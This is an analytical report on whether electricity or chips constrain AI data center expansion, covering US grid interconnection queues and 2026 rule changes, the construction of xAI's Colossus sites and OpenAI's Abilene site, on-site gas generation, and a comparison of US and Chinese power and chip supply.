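However, faster connections would not get all the missing power stations built. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. Developers also need permits, buyers for their electricity, finance and equipment. Gas capacity in the queue grew by 86 percent in 2025, to 253 GW, and most of those projects will have to wait for scarce turbines.

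The demand forecasts are uncertain too. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. Some of the estimates behind these forecasts come from utilities and can change quickly. ComEd, a utility in PJM's area, recently told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had said a year earlier. If utilities are counting speculative projects, the shortages may be smaller than PJM fears.

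Works in Progress' argument holds up fairly well for a single large training run. PJM and ERCOT could each spare 1.4 GW in most hours of the year, if local lines could carry it. The argument is weaker for an expansion of 30 GW or more, which would need new power stations as well as better connections.

### Flexible connection

A customer with a flexible connection gets power sooner but agrees that the grid operator may cut it off in the few hours when the grid is short of power. The utility can then connect the site before finishing all the upgrades needed for those hours. Works in Progress describes the choice as a trilemma: a data center can be large, connect quickly or have guaranteed power at all times, but not all three.

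According to the best available estimate, from a study cited by Works in Progress, customers willing to disconnect for 22 hours a year could add 76 GW of demand across most of the country. Each interruption would last a few hours at most. The added demand would exceed what EPRI forecasts for all American AI in 2030.

A 100-day training run lasts 2,400 hours, so even if all 22 hours fell within it and the computers stopped, the run would take less than 1 percent longer. The site could instead keep running on batteries. At $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, covering 1 GW would cost $1.3 billion, or about 4 percent of Bye's estimate for the whole project. Many data centers already have backup generators that could do the same job, though pollution limits may restrict how long they can run.

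The 76 GW is a total for a very large area, so it doesn't establish how much power any particular site could get. AES Ohio, a small utility in PJM's area, expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Lines built for the old demand might be unable to carry that much in ordinary hours, as well as at the peak. A flexible customer still has to wait for the transformers in its substation. Flexibility removes the wait for upgrades elsewhere in the network, which may be the longest part of the delay in a crowded area.

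Texas already connects power stations in this way by default, and Works in Progress says this is a large part of why they get through ERCOT's queue faster than any other. Nationally, 87 percent of the capacity in connection requests is for the slower, guaranteed kind. Grid operators don't pay power stations with flexible connections for being available at peak times, so many developers prefer to wait. A state that cared mainly about speed would choose flexible connections.

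### The rules in late 2026

Federal and Texas rules for large customers were both still changing in late 2026. The federal changes began in October 2025, when the Department of Energy asked FERC to standardize how large customers connect. FERC has traditionally left connections for retail customers to the states. In June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional operators it regulates instead of writing one national rule. The law firm Willkie argues in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that issuing separate orders makes them harder for states to challenge in court. The firm expects the orders to shorten the queues in the long term but to have little immediate effect.

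FERC's order to PJM proposes to define a large customer as a new site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69,000 volts and not sharing a connection with a power station. The order required PJM to justify its existing rules or explain how it would change them. FERC wanted clear procedures for applications and studies, more openness about upgrade costs and new services for flexible customers.

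PJM wanted to be able to cut off large customers that had not arranged for matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan would have tied the two queues together, since a data center wanting uninterrupted power might have had to wait for a new power station to connect first.

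The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study power stations and large customers together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Studying them together could save time and money, because a power station built close to a data center may reduce the need for new lines. The proposal needs FERC's approval. The one-year limit covers only the study, and the utility would still have to build any grid upgrades found necessary.

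PJM's area already has some quicker routes to a connection. Data centers that share a connection with a power station can get interim service before all the upgrades are complete if they accept interruptions, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A July 2026 filing by PJM describes a fast track for new power stations that takes up to ten large projects a year. A developer can also take over the connection rights of a power station that is closing. A state could similarly reuse the connections of old power stations and perhaps those of closed factories.

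On June 18, 2026, Texas regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT will study customers of 75 MW or more in groups, starting with Batch Zero, and divide the available grid capacity among them. Customers can also choose a flexible connection or build their own generation. ERCOT (2026) planned to open applications for the second group in the summer of 2027 and publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero that fall. Batch Zero is mainly for projects that ERCOT or the utilities have already studied, so a new applicant would have to wait for a later group.

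On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections until the state had audited the queue. The 2027 dates predate the pause and may slip. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). BloombergNEF, a research company, estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In late August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

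### Waiting times under peacetime rules

All these waiting times come from private applicants following peacetime rules. A government attempting a breakout could move its own site to the front of the queue and pay for upgrades later. It could also overrule local opposition, which has become a serious obstacle for private developers. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Emergency powers might also let the government redirect electricity from existing customers.

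The power-station records give a rough idea of how much time this could save. A typical project takes five years or more, and over three of those years pass before anyone signs an agreement. Much of that time is spent waiting in a backlog. PJM's proposal suggests that operators could study even a large group of projects within a year, and studying a single priority project might take much less. Building the connection would be harder to speed up, although a government could take transformers meant for other customers.

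The American records are a weaker guide to countries where the government owns the grid and decides which projects to connect. Even for the United States, they cover only requests for new connections and leave out most of the latent capacity already on the grid.

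## Construction histories: what arrived last at the largest sites

A long wait for a grid connection matters less if a developer can run its computers without one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, has done this at two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, combines grid power with its own gas plant. The construction dates of these three sites give some idea of whether power, chips or buildings delayed them.

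Developers coordinate their orders, so the input that arrives last is not always the binding constraint. A company that expects power in June will ask for its chips in June. If the chips come a week late, they arrive last even though the company chose the June date to match the power. A gap of many months is therefore better evidence than a gap of a few weeks that the later input was the constraint.

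### Colossus

xAI put its first large data center, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory, so it had a building from the start but very little electricity. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site had 8 MW available and that xAI would spend $24 million on a substation to provide another 150 MW. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a research firm that follows energy projects, utilities had suggested that power for the first computers would take years. xAI brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 instead, and the first computers were running by September.

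In January 2025 the generators were still running while the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), prepared to supply the first 150 MW. MLGW's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that the amount of energy the area could provide was "a physics problem, not a political problem". The new substation began supplying the site on May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

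The grid supply arrived last, about eight months after the first computers started. The delay did xAI little harm because it had rented generators. Without them, most of its chips would have sat idle until May.

The grid connection also came much faster than the utilities' estimates had implied, less than a year after the project was announced. The location probably helped. MLGW (2025) describes the industrial park as having significant existing infrastructure, and one of its tenants is a gas power station owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates most of the region's electricity. Connecting a site far from such equipment might have taken much longer.

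xAI asked for a second 150 MW, which MLGW expected to deliver in the fall of 2025 if TVA approved. Cleanview believes from satellite images that this supply is now in place. By May 2026, xAI had removed most of the turbines but kept 12, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW, so the site had roughly 500 MW in all.

The turbines caused a dispute over air pollution. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI had permission for 15, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. It received a permit for 15 permanent turbines that July, ten months after the first computers started running.

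### Colossus 2

xAI developed its second site without waiting for a grid connection. It used a warehouse built in 2023 and began clearing the land beside it in February 2025. In July, MLGW was supplying about 0.5 MW there under an ordinary service agreement and had no contract to power the supercomputer (MLGW 2025). Cleanview found that the site's computers still had no utility power in May 2026.

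xAI had considered putting dozens of turbines at the Memphis site, as Hardiman, in *Chamber*, reported. It put them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power plant, and sends the electricity to Memphis over its own lines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have expected faster approval in Mississippi. Gas supply may have been another reason, because the Memphis building has only a small domestic gas line.

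Power seems to have come last for the first group of computers. On September 8, 2025, the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of computers, but xAI had not fully connected the turbines. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI estimates that the first 239 MW of IT power was running by then. The gap was at most six weeks, and the chips may not have been ready earlier.

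Power is no longer the obvious bottleneck at Colossus 2. Power and cooling arrived almost together as the site grew to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. Epoch AI calculated in June that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. For the next stage, due in early 2027, it expects enough power for 1.5 GW of computers but enough cooling for only 1.4 GW, unless xAI brings in mobile coolers.

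xAI seems to have saved time by doing without much spare capacity. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in mid-May, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. At the ratio of facility to IT power that Epoch AI assumes by default, 946 MW of computers would need the same 1.3 GW. Unless xAI added many more turbines before June, it had almost no margin for breakdowns, instead of the 30 to 70 percent that Spencer and colleagues calculated.

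### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP.

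When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down in May, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department took xAI's side. On October 19 the court refused the department's request to end the case. On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's own request and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, so the case continues.

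The financial penalty may not deter xAI much. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, a full year would cost about $1.2 billion, which is less than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic alone has agreed to pay xAI for computing at the two Memphis sites. An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious.

In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Southaven with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none by mid-May. If xAI had waited for that permit before generating any power, it would have lost at least five months. A government attempting a breakout might waive its own pollution rules, but this case shows that official support does not always stop private lawsuits.

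### Abilene

Abilene had a large grid connection before construction of the data center began. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes a 200 MW substation that dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024. The developer, Crusoe, began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering them in June 2025, and the first of eight buildings was fully running in late September, 16 months after land clearing began.

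Power was therefore not the last input to arrive for the first building. Epoch AI considers the old substation large enough for the first two buildings, although it estimates their peak demand at 288 MW. On-site gas turbines may have covered the difference.

The next buildings needed a new power supply. In January 2026, a second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, was nearly complete. By March 24, the on-site gas plant and Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished. Epoch AI at first counted all four buildings as operating, but on April 22 Oracle reported only 200 MW in use, so the estimate of facility power in *Epoch AI's OpenAI Stargate (2026)* fell from 0.6 GW to 0.3 GW. Epoch AI now thinks Buildings 3 and 4 started operating in late May.

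The computers started about two months after the gas plant looked finished. In between, crews were probably still fitting out the halls and installing chips, though they may also have been testing electrical equipment, since the two kinds of work look the same from outside. Labor was also scarce. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that companies in Abilene have been paying inflated wages and housing workers on site.

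Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figure of 824 MW for November assumes that the last two buildings took as long to finish as Building 3 did. Construction and fitting out seem to have limited how fast the site grew, but only because it started with a substation and had a gas plant to help supply the later buildings.

### From land clearing to one gigawatt

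Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) estimated that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's newsletter that month reported, as the main finding, that the fastest sites take two years or less. These figures depended on forecasts. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW in February 2026, a year after land clearing, and Abilene to reach it in July.

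Colossus 2 and Abilene were both about four months late. According to Epoch AI's current dates, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW by mid-June 2026, within 16 months, and Abilene passed it around the beginning of November, after 29 months. These delays are small for projects of this size, and the range is still a fair guide to how fast a well-prepared company can build.

A state starting from nothing would need longer, because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, or from local permits showing that work has begun. By then a developer has usually found the land and made plans for power. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time from buying land to delivering a data center at more than four years in some cases. Colossus 2 also had a head start, with a large empty building and an old power plant nearby.

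The end dates are approximate too. Where Epoch AI has no direct evidence that a building is running, it assumes the building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, provided that power and cooling are in place. Its estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two, although they were almost exact in the two cases it could check.

### Ways to generate power on site

Large gas turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each. xAI has ordered five from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility, with a total capacity of 1.9 GW. Large turbines get the most electricity from their fuel, especially when their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine. At Bye's figure of $3.5 billion per gigawatt, they cost much less than the chips. But the wait for one is about five years, and when one fails, the site loses hundreds of megawatts at once.

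Smaller turbines are much faster to get, if any are available to rent or buy. The models at Southaven produce roughly 16 to 50 MW each, and many fit on trailers. Between March and May 2026, xAI installed 19 more, totaling about 500 MW. Smaller turbines use more gas than larger ones for the same electricity and can pollute heavily without extra controls. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, which is less than two months of Anthropic's payments.

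The supply of rental turbines is limited, however. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, xAI's main rental partner, has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67 percent of its order book. The whole order book is about 1,700 MW, so even a government that took over every contract in it would soon need new turbines.

Gas engines work like very large truck engines. Most produce less than 20 MW each, so a developer can add them gradually and loses little power when one stops. They have many moving parts and need frequent maintenance. They appeal to buyers mainly because they are made in different factories from large turbines, including those of Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, so buyers can avoid the turbine queue.

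Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide, which makes air permits easier to get. They cost more per kilowatt than turbines, and most need a gas pipeline. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, has grown quickly by selling to data centers.

Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor an air permit, but they take up a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a constant 1 GW would require at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometers. At the battery price given earlier ($1,300 per kilowatt for four hours), 16 hours of storage would cost $5.2 billion, not including the panels. The site would also need backup for cloudy weeks. At Colossus, a local power company is building 100 MW of solar, which would supply about 5 percent of what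 the site can draw.

Makers of the most sought-after equipment can choose their customers. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold three to four years of output from their main product lines. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. New factories take two to three years to build.

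### How many data centers will leave the grid?

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also employs Knuhtsen and colleagues, forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026, *US Grid Constraints*). It expects data center construction to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, while the grid gains only 15 to 20 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak times.

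If both numbers are right, about three-quarters of the new sites in 2030 would need another source of power, even if data centers took all of the grid's new capacity that year. But this result depends heavily on the demand forecast. If construction stayed at 21 GW a year, the grid's additions could cover most of it, though other customers also need some of that capacity. An increase of 84 GW in one year would also be larger than EPRI's forecast of about 50 GW for all American AI in 2030, although SemiAnalysis counts every kind of data center.

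The forecast also measures spare capacity at peak times, so some of these sites might be able to use flexible grid connections instead of building their own power plants.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It builds its *Datacenter Industry Model* for cloud companies, chip vendors and investors, and its article on grid constraints advertises a related energy model. It has a reason to be accurate, since clients would notice repeated mistakes, but also a reason to make the market for on-site power look important. Outsiders cannot check much of the forecast because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data instead of publishing it.

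Projects already under way give less support for such a rapid change. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported in July 2026 that Cleanview had counted 59 data centers, with about 90 GW of planned capacity, that would generate some of their own power. Occam Edge found only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 GW, that use mainly on-site power. The two firms count differently, but most of the 90 GW is evidently in projects that would also have a grid connection or are less certain to go ahead.

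The Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. At a much smaller off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours and the operator had to run diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that off-grid power is "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that much of the planned capacity would never appear.

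These failures matter more to a company with paying customers than to a state trying to build quickly. A state might accept losing several days of computing if it could start a year earlier. A site that could not get any fuel would be a bigger problem.

### A pipeline and two permits in New Mexico

On-site power can take longer than expected, as it did at Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, another Stargate site. The original plan called for two gas plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that each plant had to emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year to avoid the stricter rules for major polluters. The applications listed emissions of 248.90 and 249.97 tons, but state officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

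The officials then received about 7,000 comments, postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing. The developer had also not secured its turbines. Its application for one plant listed 34 machines of two types, "depending on availability for purchase". In April 2026, Oracle abandoned the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons.

The fuel cells needed just as reliable a gas supply, and the site had no pipeline. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough to generate about 2.4 GW at 50 percent efficiency. The contract required it to be working by August 2026, but New Mexico refused permission to cross state land, and the company could not get approval from the state's historic preservation office in time. In May, FERC began a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect the site in the first half of 2027,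 but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029.

Power is probably the binding constraint at this site, even though Oracle chose to avoid the grid. A large gas pipeline can take as long to approve as a transmission line. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that permits for on-site gas are easier to get in Texas, which is why some developers prefer it. A state planning a breakout would benefit from choosing sites beside existing pipelines, but its rivals could look for new power plants there.

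### Equipment damage from AI's changing demand

Power demand during training swings too fast for most generators to follow. More than three dozen power experts described the effects to Bloomberg for *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026). Several knew of small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One reported cracks in the gas turbines at Colossus, and another had seen cracked turbines at smaller sites in Britain.

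Batteries can absorb the changes, but operators have sometimes had to replace them within months or even weeks. Software can also keep chips busy with meaningless calculations during pauses, which protects the equipment but wastes electricity. The problem is milder at a site connected to the grid, because the changes are spread across thousands of other generators and customers.

A person who finances data centers told Malik that some of them run only about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 125 days, assuming the developer saves progress often enough to lose little work at each stop. That much downtime would be a heavy loss for a company selling computing by the hour, but a 25-day delay is short compared with most waits for a grid connection.

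Data centers that require near-perfect reliability take longer to power. A planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas will start receiving power in 2028 instead of 2027 because its developers need more time to design a system that meets Microsoft's requirement of 99.999 percent reliability. That standard allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A state that wanted only to finish a training run could relax it and perhaps avoid most of the delay.

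### How many 2026 projects are late, and why?

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of new American data centers that year but found only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets soon reported that nearly half of planned projects faced delay or cancellation. One of these reports, quoted in Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*, named shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries as a major cause.

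Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the 5 GW figure is far too low, because just two of the largest cloud companies have more than that under construction. They also object to counting projects that had no financing, equipment or grid agreement and could never have opened in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast by about 1 percent for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they rent.

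Other evidence suggests that SemiAnalysis is right about the headlines but may be too optimistic about the total. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction, expects 14 to 16 GW in 2026, not the widely quoted 21 GW. That is about a quarter to a third less than SemiAnalysis forecasts, but more than the 12 GW that Sightline expected before any delays. All three firms sell their data and include different projects, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement is about actual delays.

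The causes of individual delays are clearer. DataOne, the developer of a 300 MW site in New Jersey, promised the first 50 MW within four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took longer still, so the 50 MW probably took 10 or 11 months. Core Scientific blamed delays at its site in Denton, Texas, on permits, bad weather and a redesign for newer Nvidia chips. A shortage of grid power does not seem to have been the main problem at either site.

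At other sites, power causes the delay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they cannot get transformers or high-voltage breakers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of both equipment and skilled labor. Power thus explains some of the longest delays, but many of the shorter ones come from ordinary construction problems that would also slow a breakout.

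### The sites missing from the histories

Colossus, Colossus 2 and Abilene are well documented because their owners managed to build them. Epoch AI leaves out projects that have not started construction, so a developer that spent three years looking for power and then gave up would not appear in its data. The finished sites therefore make power look easier to get than it is for a typical project.

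For a state attempting a breakout, that bias matters less at first, because the state would also choose the best sites. It could look for places like those in Memphis and Abilene, with an empty warehouse, a disused power plant or a substation with spare capacity, though companies are already using many of the best ones. The first gigawatt might take little more than a year, as at Colossus 2, but a state might not be able to build ten such sites at once in the same time, because they would compete for the same small turbines, transformers and electricians.

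## A comparison of the United States and China: power or chips

China builds power stations much faster than the United States but has far fewer AI chips. Comparing the two countries is therefore a rough test of whether electricity or chips limit AI more. If electricity were the tighter limit, China should have more AI computing capacity than the United States.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
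| Generating capacity | 1,318 GW | about 3,900 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 53 GW | about 540 GW |
| AI computing capacity, early 2026 | about 11 million H100-equivalents | about 1.6 million H100-equivalents |

The US total comes from the Energy Information Administration, as cited by CSIS, and is more than a year old. The 2025 US additions come from the same agency and don't subtract retirements. The figures for China come from its National Energy Administration.

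The computing figures are rougher because they combine three sources. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the United States has almost three-quarters of the world total. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's.

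China's lead in electricity is smaller than it looks, because most of its new capacity is solar and wind, which may produce little when demand peaks. CSIS reports that the US grid operator PJM counts only 13 percent of a solar farm's rated output when it plans for peak demand. But even if all 540 GW of China's new capacity were solar and counted at that rate, it would come to about 70 GW, more than the full rated capacity of everything the United States added.

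*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) calls the imbalance in electricity the "electron gap". Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people there treated energy as "a given". Yet China has three times the generating capacity of the United States and a seventh of the AI computing, so chips seem to have mattered more so far.

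### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any data center in the world, although New Carlisle has more power.

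Cottier and Bye worked out from rooftop cooling equipment that four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

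Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site for two reasons. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the site at 170 MW of IT power, while Colossus 2 has 946 MW, or 5.6 times as much. Colossus 2 also gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, since it needs roughly 0.83 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at Horinger.

The gap looks similar measured in chips. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times the H100's. If Colossus 2 uses only Nvidia chips of that class, it has around 450,000 of them, four times as many chips as Horinger. Each would have about 3.5 times the peak speed of a 910C.

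Nobody outside Huawei has measured the efficiency of the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI calculates it from chip specifications and its model of the site. But SemiAnalysis found a similar difference between a complete Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, and Nvidia's GB200 racks. The Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

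A shortage of electricity does not seem to be holding back the data centers in Horinger. Epoch AI assumes that computers fill about 76 percent of the rack space, the reported average for the district, so almost a quarter may be empty. One building was complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but Epoch AI saw no sign that it was fully running until May 2026. Scarce chips could explain both the empty racks and the delay, but so could late cooling equipment or a lack of customers.

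Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI estimates on its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page that one of them has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW of IT power.

### How a less efficient chip raises the power bill

A country that can't get efficient chips can do the same training run with a larger number of inefficient ones, but it then needs more electricity. The run of 10^28 operations in 8-bit, lasting 100 days at 40 percent utilization, needs about 1.35 million H100-equivalents, whichever chips supply them.

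| | Nvidia Blackwell | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 540,000 | 1.8 million |
| Power | 1.4 GW | 3.2–3.5 GW |
| Computing needed, as a share of the maker's 2026 output | 6% | 150% |

The power range assumes that Huawei's chips are 2.3 to 2.5 times less efficient than Blackwell chips. At the upper end, the run would use about 5 billion kilowatt-hours more than on Blackwell chips. Even at American prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost $0.8 to $1 billion. Data centers with enough chips for the run would cost more than $100 billion at Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, so the extra electricity would add less than 1 percent.

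Getting the chips would be much harder, because the training run would need more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Abundant electricity lets China use inefficient chips, but it doesn't increase the supply of them.

The table probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, and immature software tends to leave chips waiting for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers present, so it went back to Nvidia. If utilization were 20 percent instead of 40, the run in the table would need 3.6 million chips and up to 7 GW. That much power would be difficult to bring to one site, but it is only a tenth of the 70 GW that China added in 2025 on the most cautious count.

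### Why China has so few chips

Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It will make about a quarter as many chips, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and Huawei's chips are much slower. In H100-equivalents, its output will be about 880,000 and Nvidia's will be 23 million.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could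 make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

Processors are scarce too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 2.9 million dies, or pieces of silicon, for Huawei's earlier AI chips. Huawei now relies more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that loses many large dies to defects. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC devoted a fairly small part of its capacity to Huawei's Ascend AI chips because phone processors were better business. In a breakout, the government could order SMIC to switch, so the phone production lines are a form of latent capacity. But the extra processors would be little use without more memory.

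Huawei's move to Chinese manufacturing has made its newest chip, the Ascend 950, slower in some respects. The chip has smaller dies, probably to reduce the number of defects, and about half the peak speed of an H100. Epoch AI projects that a building due at Horinger in 2028 will use these chips and add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at the site today.

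Chinese plans for power and buildings already far exceed the supply of chips. VNET's campus at Ulanqab is part of a 10 GW program. If the program's other sites were as efficient as this one, the whole program would need at least five years of Huawei's chip output at the 2026 rate. A separate campus in the same city has a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026).

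Huawei has postponed global sales of its AI chips because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

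Importing chips would greatly increase China's AI computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need about 4.5 GW, which China could probably supply. Chips are therefore China's binding constraint, and more electricity without more chips would add little capacity.

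### Do American chips sit idle for lack of power?

CSIS argued in a 2025 paper that electricity was the binding constraint on American computing, and that the largest cloud companies could not get enough of it to run the chips they already owned. It gave no source for the claim about idle chips. OpenAI, which itself needs a great deal of electricity, funded the paper.

A later paper, CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, argues that power supply, not chips, limits how quickly companies can deploy new AI computing. Its most prominent industry evidence comes from ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. ASML warned investors that energy use could cap AI training if the industry did not deal with cost and power. The warning was about the future, so it doesn't establish that power was already the limit.

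The best-known firsthand account came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in an interview in late 2025, some months after the first CSIS paper. He said that Microsoft was short of power rather than chips, and that chips would sit idle without "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with electricity connected. A company may lack warm shells because either the substation or the building is late. Nadella was speaking for one company and did not say how many chips were idle.

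Executives have reasons to blame electricity when growth disappoints investors. The host of a Latitude Media podcast was sure that power was a real bottleneck for data centers but warned that it could become "a comfortable scapegoat". Nadella's account is good evidence that there was nowhere to install some chips in 2025, but it does not establish that this was common across the industry or is still true.

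### Shortages of chips and memory

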